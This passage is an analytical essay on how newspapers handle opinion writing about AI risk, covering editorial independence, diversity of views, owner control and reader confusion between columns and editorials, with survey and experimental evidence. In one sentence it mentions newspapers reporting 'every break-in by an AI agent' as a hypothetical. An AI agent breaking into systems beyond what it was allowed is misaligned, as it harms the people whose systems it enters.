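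The claim about endorsement is true, but it proves less than editors sometimes suggest. The Times did not adopt Cotton's opinion by printing it. Its employees were complaining about what the essay might cause, though, and those effects would be the same whether or not the paper agreed with him. A newspaper is still responsible for deciding to give a writer a large audience, even when it isn't responsible for the writer's opinion. (Whether readers notice the difference is another matter.)

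Krugman's columns on Iraq are good evidence for the value of independence. He wrote that managers urged him in tense meetings to tone down his criticism, but that the paper published the columns as written. If he had deferred to the managers, readers would have lost one of the few opponents of the war on that page.

But independence doesn't make a columnist careful. Bennet once described columnists as people "paid to have very, very strong convictions", and a writer with that job may sound surer about AI than the evidence allows. Kingsbury called columnists one of the best tools for keeping subscribers. That gives a paper a reason to keep a popular dissenter, but also to hire writers who tell subscribers what they already believe.

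### How diverse are the pages?

Even if all three premises are true, a newspaper still has to publish writers who disagree. The research on whether newspapers do this is discouraging, though much of it is old. *Source and content diversity in Op-Ed Pages* (Day and Golan, 2005) analysed op-eds on gay marriage, affirmative action and the death penalty in The New York Times and The Washington Post between 1999 and 2003. Day and Golan found limited diversity both in who wrote and in which side the writers took, and judged this inconsistent with the original purpose of the op-ed page.

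The liberal media watchdog FAIR found something similar at the same two papers in the three weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It counted 44 columns that clearly stressed a military response and almost none that urged diplomacy or the use of international law. FAIR opposed the coverage it was measuring, and the weeks after an attack are unusual. But readers had a great need for opposing views in those weeks, and both papers had a page meant to supply them.

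Other studies have measured diversity by gender and ideology. Harp, Bachmann and Loke examined the op-ed pages of ten American newspapers and found that women were writing more about politics and the economy but remained a minority of authors. Media Matters, a progressive group, reported that for every American newspaper that ran more progressive than conservative syndicated columnists, three ran more conservatives. Neither result is much evidence of the range of opinion on AI, since a page with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives could be unanimous about it.

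Some opinion pages print a range of views on AI risk. The Los Angeles Times has published Anita Chabria and Michael Hiltzik, and the Wall Street Journal has published Peggy Noonan and Jason Riley.

The New York Times has also shifted its opinion pages from unsigned editorials toward columnists. It published three editorials a day when Kingsbury took over and one a week by January 2025, while the number of columnists grew by roughly half. That leaves more room for columnists to disagree with each other.

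A paper can also defend a narrow opinion page by pointing to its competitors. In its reply to the newsroom, the Journal's board wrote that its pages "offer an alternative to the uniform progressive views" in most other media, Roush reported. On this argument, diversity among newspapers matters more than diversity within each one. That works for someone who reads several papers, but someone who subscribes only to the Journal depends on its editors to print Noonan as well as Riley.

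### If the board believes the danger is real

If an editorial board thinks there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone, printing a columnist's confident dismissal of the risk can seem irresponsible. The column might help persuade a government to do nothing, and no correction could repair the result. A board that considers the alarm harmful has the same problem with alarming columns. The Washington Post's board blamed an "irrational frenzy" about AI after the shooting in Indianapolis, so it could argue that such columns encourage violence.

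The best reply is that the board is itself uncertain. If it puts the chance of extinction at 10%, it thinks survival is nine times as likely, so it can hardly treat a columnist who expects survival as a crank. It may still think the columnist reckless for wanting to do nothing about a 10% risk, but that is a disagreement about policy, and readers need to hear both sides of it.

Experts disagree as well. Hubinger's figure is far from the 70% that Marcus Williams gave for a future without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. An editor who rejected every column that differed from one of these estimates would be deciding a question that specialists haven't settled.

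Boards have also been wrong about matters of life and death. If the Times had rejected columns that contradicted its managers' judgment on high-stakes subjects, it would have rejected Krugman's columns on Iraq. A rule against dissent on the gravest subjects would apply where a board's mistakes do the most harm.

This reply has limits, because every science has open questions and an editor can always find some uncertainty to justify printing a dissenter. Hiatt used it for climate change too, saying that there was a lot more to learn and that it was healthy for one of the Post's many columnists to cast doubt on the consensus. The argument is much stronger for AI extinction than it was for whether the planet was warming, because experts disagree about the main question in AI extinction. It would weaken if AI researchers came to agree.

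Uncertainty about AI risk does not excuse false statements or oblige a paper to give each side equal space. A board that is alarmed about AI can fact-check a sceptical column, print it and respond in its next editorial, and a board that fears panic can do the same with a column that predicts extinction.

### May the owner narrow the range?

Jeff Bezos departed sharply from the Post's earlier practice when he instructed its opinion section to support personal liberties and free markets. David Shipley, the opinion editor who resigned over the instruction, had favoured putting writers with "diametrically opposed views" in conversation, according to *Washington Post opinions editor David Shipley on gearing up*. People disagree about whether Bezos broke a norm or used an ordinary right.

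Limiting the range of views on an opinion page can be defended as an ordinary right, because somebody has to choose what a newspaper prints and no writer is entitled to a column. The New York Times describes its editorials as the voice of "the board, its editor and the publisher", according to PolitiFact's *New York Times Editorial Board*. Magazines with a declared outlook hire writers who share it, and few people object. Bezos also announced his policy openly, so readers who wanted a wider range of views could go elsewhere.

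Bezos arguably broke the norm because it protects signed columns, not editorials, and he restricted columnists as well as the editorial board. An owner who sets only the board's position leaves columnists free to contradict it. The Post had also made promises to its readers. Eugene Meyer, who bought the paper in 1933, wrote that its duty was to readers and the public, "not to the private interests of its owners". The Post still included that principle in its published policies in 2020, seven years after Bezos bought it.

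An owner can also give up some of this power. When Rupert Murdoch bought the Journal in 2007, the selling family insisted on an independent committee to protect the paper's integrity. It later won an amendment that bars the owner from changing the editorial page editor's role without the committee's agreement. This gives the editor who publishes Noonan some protection from the owner, though it doesn't guarantee her a column.

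Bezos acted within his legal rights, but he broke the norm. An owner may run a newspaper with one outlook, but the paper then loses part of the case for pluralism. If its columnists and its board all oppose an AI pause, readers can't treat the columnists' agreement as independent support, because the owner narrowed the range of views before they wrote.

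## How readers judge where a paper stands

Many Americans are unsure of the terms newspapers use to distinguish the paper's own position from its writers' opinions. Online, an article can also lose its label or its author's name before anyone reads it.

### What readers know

The most useful survey is the Media Insight Project's *Americans and the News Media* (2018), for which interviewers questioned 2,019 American adults between March 21 and April 17 of that year, with a margin of error of three percentage points. The project belongs to the American Press Institute and the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

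In a survey reported in the American Press Institute's *Confusion about what's news and what's opinion is a big problem*, researchers gave people a list of journalistic terms and asked, "How familiar are you with each term or concept?" The table shows the share who knew each term only a little or not at all.

| Term or distinction | Little or no familiarity |
|---|---|
| Op-ed | 50% |
| Reporter and columnist | 28% |
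| Editorial and news story | 27% |
| Political endorsement | 19% |

These figures measure what people think they know. Someone who wrongly believes that "editorial" means any opinion article could have answered "very familiar". The survey also left out the distinction between an editorial and a column, the one that matters for Peggy Noonan and the Journal's board. A person can know that a columnist isn't a reporter and still assume that she gives the paper's opinion.

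A second question was how easily people could tell opinion from news reporting. In the news media generally, 55% found it easy, compared with 75% for the outlet they used most and 47% for national newspapers. On social media, 43% found it easy and 32% found it difficult. According to the American Press Institute, 59% of newspaper subscribers found it easy in national newspapers, against 43% of non-subscribers. Someone who follows a link to a single column probably has more in common with the non-subscribers.

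Journalists rated the public's understanding even lower than the public did. The American Press Institute reported that, in a companion survey, only 12% of journalists thought the public had a strong grasp of the difference between an editorial and a news story.

Pew Research Center (2018) tested whether a little over 5,000 American adults could tell five factual statements from five opinions, and 26% recognised all five factual statements as factual. The share can be that low even when people judge most statements correctly. If they judged each statement independently and got it right 76% of the time, about a quarter would get all five right. Telling factual statements from opinions is also a different skill from knowing whom an editorial speaks for.

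These surveys are eight years old, and newer ones with the same questions are hard to find. Familiarity with "op-ed" may well have fallen since The New York Times dropped the term in 2021. Younger adults already knew the term less well in 2018, when 21% of those under 30 were very or completely familiar with it, compared with 36% of those aged 60 or over.

### What labels can do

Newspapers could label each article by type, but in 2017 many didn't. Students examined articles from 49 publications (Duke Reporters' Lab, *Reporters' Lab study finds poor labeling on news sites*), and only 20 publications labelled an article's type even once (Wang, 2017, *How can news organizations help readers tell the difference*). Fifteen sites used the label "editorial" and just six used "column" or "columnist" (Poynter, 2017). The students did not count section names as labels, so some readers may have learned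 from the top of the page that they were in the opinion section.

Even a reader who notices the word "opinion" learns only that the article isn't news, and can't tell from that label whether the paper or one of its columnists is calling for an AI pause.

Labels are also easy to miss. Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022), in *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*, reported two online experiments in which readers paid little attention to labels and found labelled stories no more credible than unlabelled ones. Their second experiment included an explainer, a label that also tells readers what kind of story they are reading. Manafy (2019), in *Story labels alone won't restore trust*, gave figures from the Center for Media Engagement, the research group that ran the work:

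| What people saw | Couldn't recall whether there was a label | Recalled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 63% | 25% |
| Label above the story | 58% | 24% |
| Explainer inside the story | 24% | 66% |

The 25% for people who saw no label is not strictly comparable with the other two figures, because the correct answer for them was that there was no label. The two kinds of label can be compared fairly, and the explainer did almost three times as well as the other label. It didn't make people trust the story more, but that matters less here, because readers of Noonan's column only need to know whose opinion it is.

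When asked, most people in the study thought the article had carried a "news" label. If readers usually assume this, some may mistake an unlabelled column for reporting and never wonder whether the editorial board agrees with it.

Another experiment did find that labels on opinion pieces affect credibility. Otis (2022), in *The effects of transparency cues on news source credibility online*, showed 389 people four pages of imitation Google search results, with three headlines on each. Otis varied whether opinion pieces carried a label, whether the headlines leaned left or right, and whether the articles came from CNN, Fox News or no named outlet. People who saw labels rated the outlet as more credible, whatever their own politics. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the p-value was below 0.01, but the p-value doesn't show how large the effect was.

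The article grew out of Otis's dissertation, *The Effects of Opinion Labels on News Source Credibility Online*, which explains the gain by saying that labels helped readers distinguish news from opinion and an author from the outlet. Readers need the second distinction when a columnist contradicts the board.

Otis probably got different results from Peacock and colleagues because Otis asked about the credibility of an outlet, while they asked about the credibility of a story. A label might stop readers from blaming the paper for a column without changing their opinion of the column. Otis's participants also saw labelled headlines next to unlabelled ones, which may have made the labels easier to notice than a label on a single article.

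The dissertation's second experiment is less encouraging. It gave 275 people a feed of articles from several outlets and varied how prominent the labels were, but this made no difference to credibility. Otis took this as support for "source blindness", people's tendency to overlook where each item in a mixed feed comes from. Such readers might see a call for an AI pause without forming any view of the paper that published it.

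### A column without its columnist

Because editorials carry no byline, a column that loses its own online can pass for one.

One website identified Noonan's February 2026 column, which compared AI to a tsunami, only as "(WSJ)". Visitors could easily have thought the warning came from the Journal itself. Mint had left the byline off other Journal columns, which could have misled readers in the same way.

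A discussion forum post that quoted the same column on the day it came out did name Noonan, but it left out Matt Shumer's name. It began with her account of Dario Amodei's essay, then moved to a passage that summarised Shumer's. Anyone who hadn't read the column would take the "he" in that passage to be Amodei, and so credit the head of Anthropic with Shumer's claim that AI is "a general substitute for cognitive work".

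The people who replied wrote about layoffs, AI travel agents and *The Terminator*. Nobody asked whether the Journal's board agreed with Noonan, but that question would have been out of place in a conversation about losing one's job.

These two cases are only illustrations. To learn how often columnists' names disappear, a researcher could take a random sample of columns and count how many of the pages that link to or quote them name the author.

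### What readers take as evidence

Readers have been good at identifying a paper's position when the question was simple. Robinson (1974), in *The Press as King-Maker*, recalled that voters in a national survey about the 1968 presidential election accurately perceived where their favourite newspaper stood, but were generally confused about where television, radio and magazines stood.

A paper's endorsement is easy to keep track of, because readers only have to remember which of a few candidates it chose. A position on AI has several parts, and readers might remember only one of them, or hear about the position from someone who remembers only one.

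General impressions of a paper are less reliable. In *Partisan Cues and the Media*, Dalton, Beck and Huckfeldt (1998) compared what American newspapers printed about the 1992 presidential election with what the public thought. The newspapers carried several different messages about the candidates, and people's own politics shaped what they perceived as much as the content did.

The Los Angeles Times article *Study Sees No Bias in Coverage of '92 Race* (1993) reported early results from the same project. The researchers telephoned about 1,300 people in 40 counties and asked whether their local newspaper had favoured a presidential candidate in its coverage, a different question from whom it had endorsed. Of those polled, 42% saw no favourite, 40% thought the paper favoured Bill Clinton and 12% George Bush.

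The researchers found no systematic bias. Of the articles they analysed, 47% gave a negative image of Bush and 22% a negative image of Clinton, but the researchers attributed the difference to Bush's campaign, which spent much of its time attacking opponents. People who thought their paper favoured Clinton may have correctly noticed that its articles made Bush look worse, but mistaken the cause for bias. Readers could make the same mistake about AI, because a newspaper that reports every break-in by an AI agent will look alarmed about AI whatever its editorial board thinks.

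Strong feelings can also make the same coverage look hostile to both sides. In a 1985 experiment, Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports were biased against its side. If people respond to coverage of AI in the same way, someone who fears AI and someone who welcomes it could both conclude from the same opinion page that the paper was against them.

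It is sometimes reasonable to guess a board's position from the news pages. *The Slant of the News* (Kahn and Kenney, 2002) examined coverage of more than 60 Senate campaigns over three election years and found that news articles favored the candidate the paper had endorsed. But Dalton told the Los Angeles Times that endorsements clearly had not affected news coverage of the 1992 presidential race. Perhaps a paper has more influence over how people see a Senate race in its own state, where it does more of the original reporting. Neither study covered AI, and readers can't tell which pattern a particular newspaper follows.

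Some readers also judge a paper's position by its owner, as Bernie Sanders did when he linked the Post's editorial on data centres to Jeff Bezos. Others judge it by the paper's politics, which works fairly well for taxes but badly for AI, because conservatives disagree with one another about AI, and so do progressives.

### Five links to the Journal

Suppose a reader follows five links to Journal items about AI over a few months. One is an editorial against new limits on AI. Three are columns by an alarmed columnist who wants limits, and one is a column by a colleague who doesn't. In this invented example, the reader's conclusion about where the paper stands depends heavily on how they count.

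| How the reader counts | For limits | Against limits | Conclusion about the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item once | 3 | 2 | Wants limits |
| The editorial twice, each column once | 3 | 3 | Undecided |
| Each author once | 1 | 2 | Opposes limits |
| Only the editorial | 0 | 1 | Opposes limits |

Only the last method is sound, because the four columns don't commit the paper to a position. Counting each author once gives the right answer only by luck, since the count would have been two to one for limits if the colleague had also wanted them.

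A reader can give the columns some weight and still identify the board's position. If an editorial counts *w* times as much as a column, the total is 3 for limits and 1 + *w* against, so the reader gets it right whenever *w* is greater than 2. But that threshold rises with every additional column favoring limits that the reader sees, and an editorial board may write about AI only once or twice a year.

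The links may also misrepresent the columnists. Suppose the paper published 20 columns on AI, five for limits and 15 against, and people shared each column for limits nine times as often as each one against. There would be 45 links to columns for limits for every 15 to columns against, the same three-to-one ratio as in the example. Our reader would think that most of the Journal's columns were for limits, when three-quarters were against them.

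Someone who read the whole opinion page every day would avoid that second mistake but could still make the first.

### What changes people's minds

Evidence about what persuades people can't settle where they think a newspaper stands, because a column can persuade a reader who doesn't know the paper's position, and a reader can understand an editorial and still reject it. Researchers have studied persuasion more than they have studied how readers judge a paper's position.

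The older studies compare readers of different papers. After the 1972 presidential election, Robinson studied 501 voters who had followed the campaign in a newspaper. Among Democrats, 71% of those whose paper endorsed George McGovern voted for him, compared with 46% of those whose paper endorsed Richard Nixon. After Robinson adjusted for 12 other factors, including how people had said they would vote, the gap among all voters was only seven points, 40% against 33%.

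Only 53 of the 501 respondents read a paper that endorsed McGovern, because 93% of the newspapers that endorsed anyone had chosen Nixon. People also choose what they read, though most respondents had few newspapers to choose from. Some of the remaining gap could reflect differences between readers that the survey did not measure.

In later work, Dalton and colleagues also found that a newspaper's editorial content was related to which candidate people preferred in 1992. According to the literature review in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), Druckman and Parkin (2005) found that the editorial slant of two local newspapers predicted how people judged the candidates and voted in one Senate race. *The Influence of Biased Local Newspaper Endorsements* estimated the effect of a credible endorsement at about 1.3 percentage points of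 the vote, enough to change the result only in very close elections.

Readers who correctly judge a paper's political leaning can still be wrong about its influence. Gerber and colleagues reported a field experiment in 2009, which Coppock and colleagues review, that sent randomly chosen Virginia residents the left-leaning Washington Post, the right-leaning Washington Times or neither. People who received either paper, even the Times, became more likely to support the Democratic candidate for governor.

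Coppock and colleagues ran the most direct test of opinion articles. They randomly assigned people to read either no op-ed or one of several real ones, on subjects such as Amtrak, a flat tax, Wall Street and veterans. Everyone then answered questions about all the subjects. The researchers repeated the questions after ten days in both samples they studied, and again after 30 days in one of them.

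The first group came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the second was made up of policy professionals, journalists and other elites. *Errata*, a later list of corrections, gives 3,571 people in the first group and 2,181 in the second. The op-eds moved opinions on their subjects by an average of 0.52 standard deviations in the first group and 0.28 in the second. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.52 would take a person from the middle of the unpersuaded group to about the 70th percentile, and a shift of 0.28 to about the 61st. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved by similar amounts.

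About half of the op-eds' effect on readers' opinions disappeared within ten days, but the rest had hardly changed after 30 days, according to *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), a Yale University news release. The op-eds had almost no effect on opinions about other subjects, which suggests that people responded to the arguments and did not simply become more agreeable to the researchers.

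These are large effects for a single article. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a think tank that also paid the participants. Cato published 944 op-eds in 2015, so it had reason to welcome the result. But the researchers had registered most of their analyses in advance, and Cato had agreed to let them publish whatever they found. The corrections didn't change the conclusions, but they used the original data, so they didn't test whether the results would hold with new readers.

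A more serious limit is that participants received the articles as part of a paid survey, while many people online see only a column's headline. The experiment shows how an op-ed can affect the policy opinions of people who are given it to read. It did not measure their opinions of newspapers.

A column by Noonan could therefore make readers more favourable to an AI pause whether or not they knew that her board distrusted regulation. Readers who mistook the column for the Journal's own position might even find it more persuasive, because a call to halt an industry could impress them more if it came from a paper they consider pro-business. This is a guess, but researchers could test it.

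### An experiment on AI

None of these studies asked people where a newspaper stands on AI, and no published experiment seems to have done so. A suitable one would give every participant the same column, about 700 words long, calling for a pause of several years in training more powerful AI models. The researchers would randomly vary three features of the page:

- **The byline.** Half the participants would see a columnist's name and photograph, and half would see neither.
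- **The label.** A third would see none, a third would see "Opinion", and a third would see an explainer stating that a column gives the writer's own view and that only unsigned editorials speak for the paper.
- **A contrary editorial.** Half would also read a short editorial from the same paper opposing a pause.

This makes 12 versions. An invented newspaper would be best for the main experiment, since people already have opinions about the Journal. A second experiment could use the Journal's name to measure how much those opinions matter. The researchers should also repeat the whole design with a sceptical column and an alarming editorial. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether readers gave extra weight to columns or to alarming articles.

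After reading, participants would rate the newspaper's position on a scale from −3, strongly against a pause, to +3, strongly for one. They would need a "can't tell" option, which is the right answer for anyone who saw only the column. They would then rate the columnist's position on the same scale, give their own opinion of a pause and try to recall the label. Questions about trust should come last. The researchers should also ask for participants' own opinions before the reading, so that they can measure persuasion separately.

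The scale would show how readers combine the two articles. Suppose they place the column at +3 and the editorial at −3. If they place the paper at 0, they are giving both articles equal weight. An average placement of −1.5 would mean they give the editorial three times as much weight as the column, which is enough for the reader of the five Journal items to get the board's position right. Readers who understood the rule perfectly would place the paper at −3.

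The experiment would need more people than Otis's had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 390 people for each label, or roughly 1,200 altogether. To detect whether the explainer reduces the effect of a missing byline by the same amount, they would need about 4,700. Only half of them would see the editorial, so the estimate of its weight would be less precise.

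Newspapers would learn most from the people who saw the column with an explainer but no byline, because that version is closest to a column that reaches readers without its author's name. If most of them chose "can't tell", one sentence inside the text could prevent much of the confusion. That sentence would also be more likely than a label at the top of a web page to be copied along with the column, though someone quoting only part of the column could leave it out.
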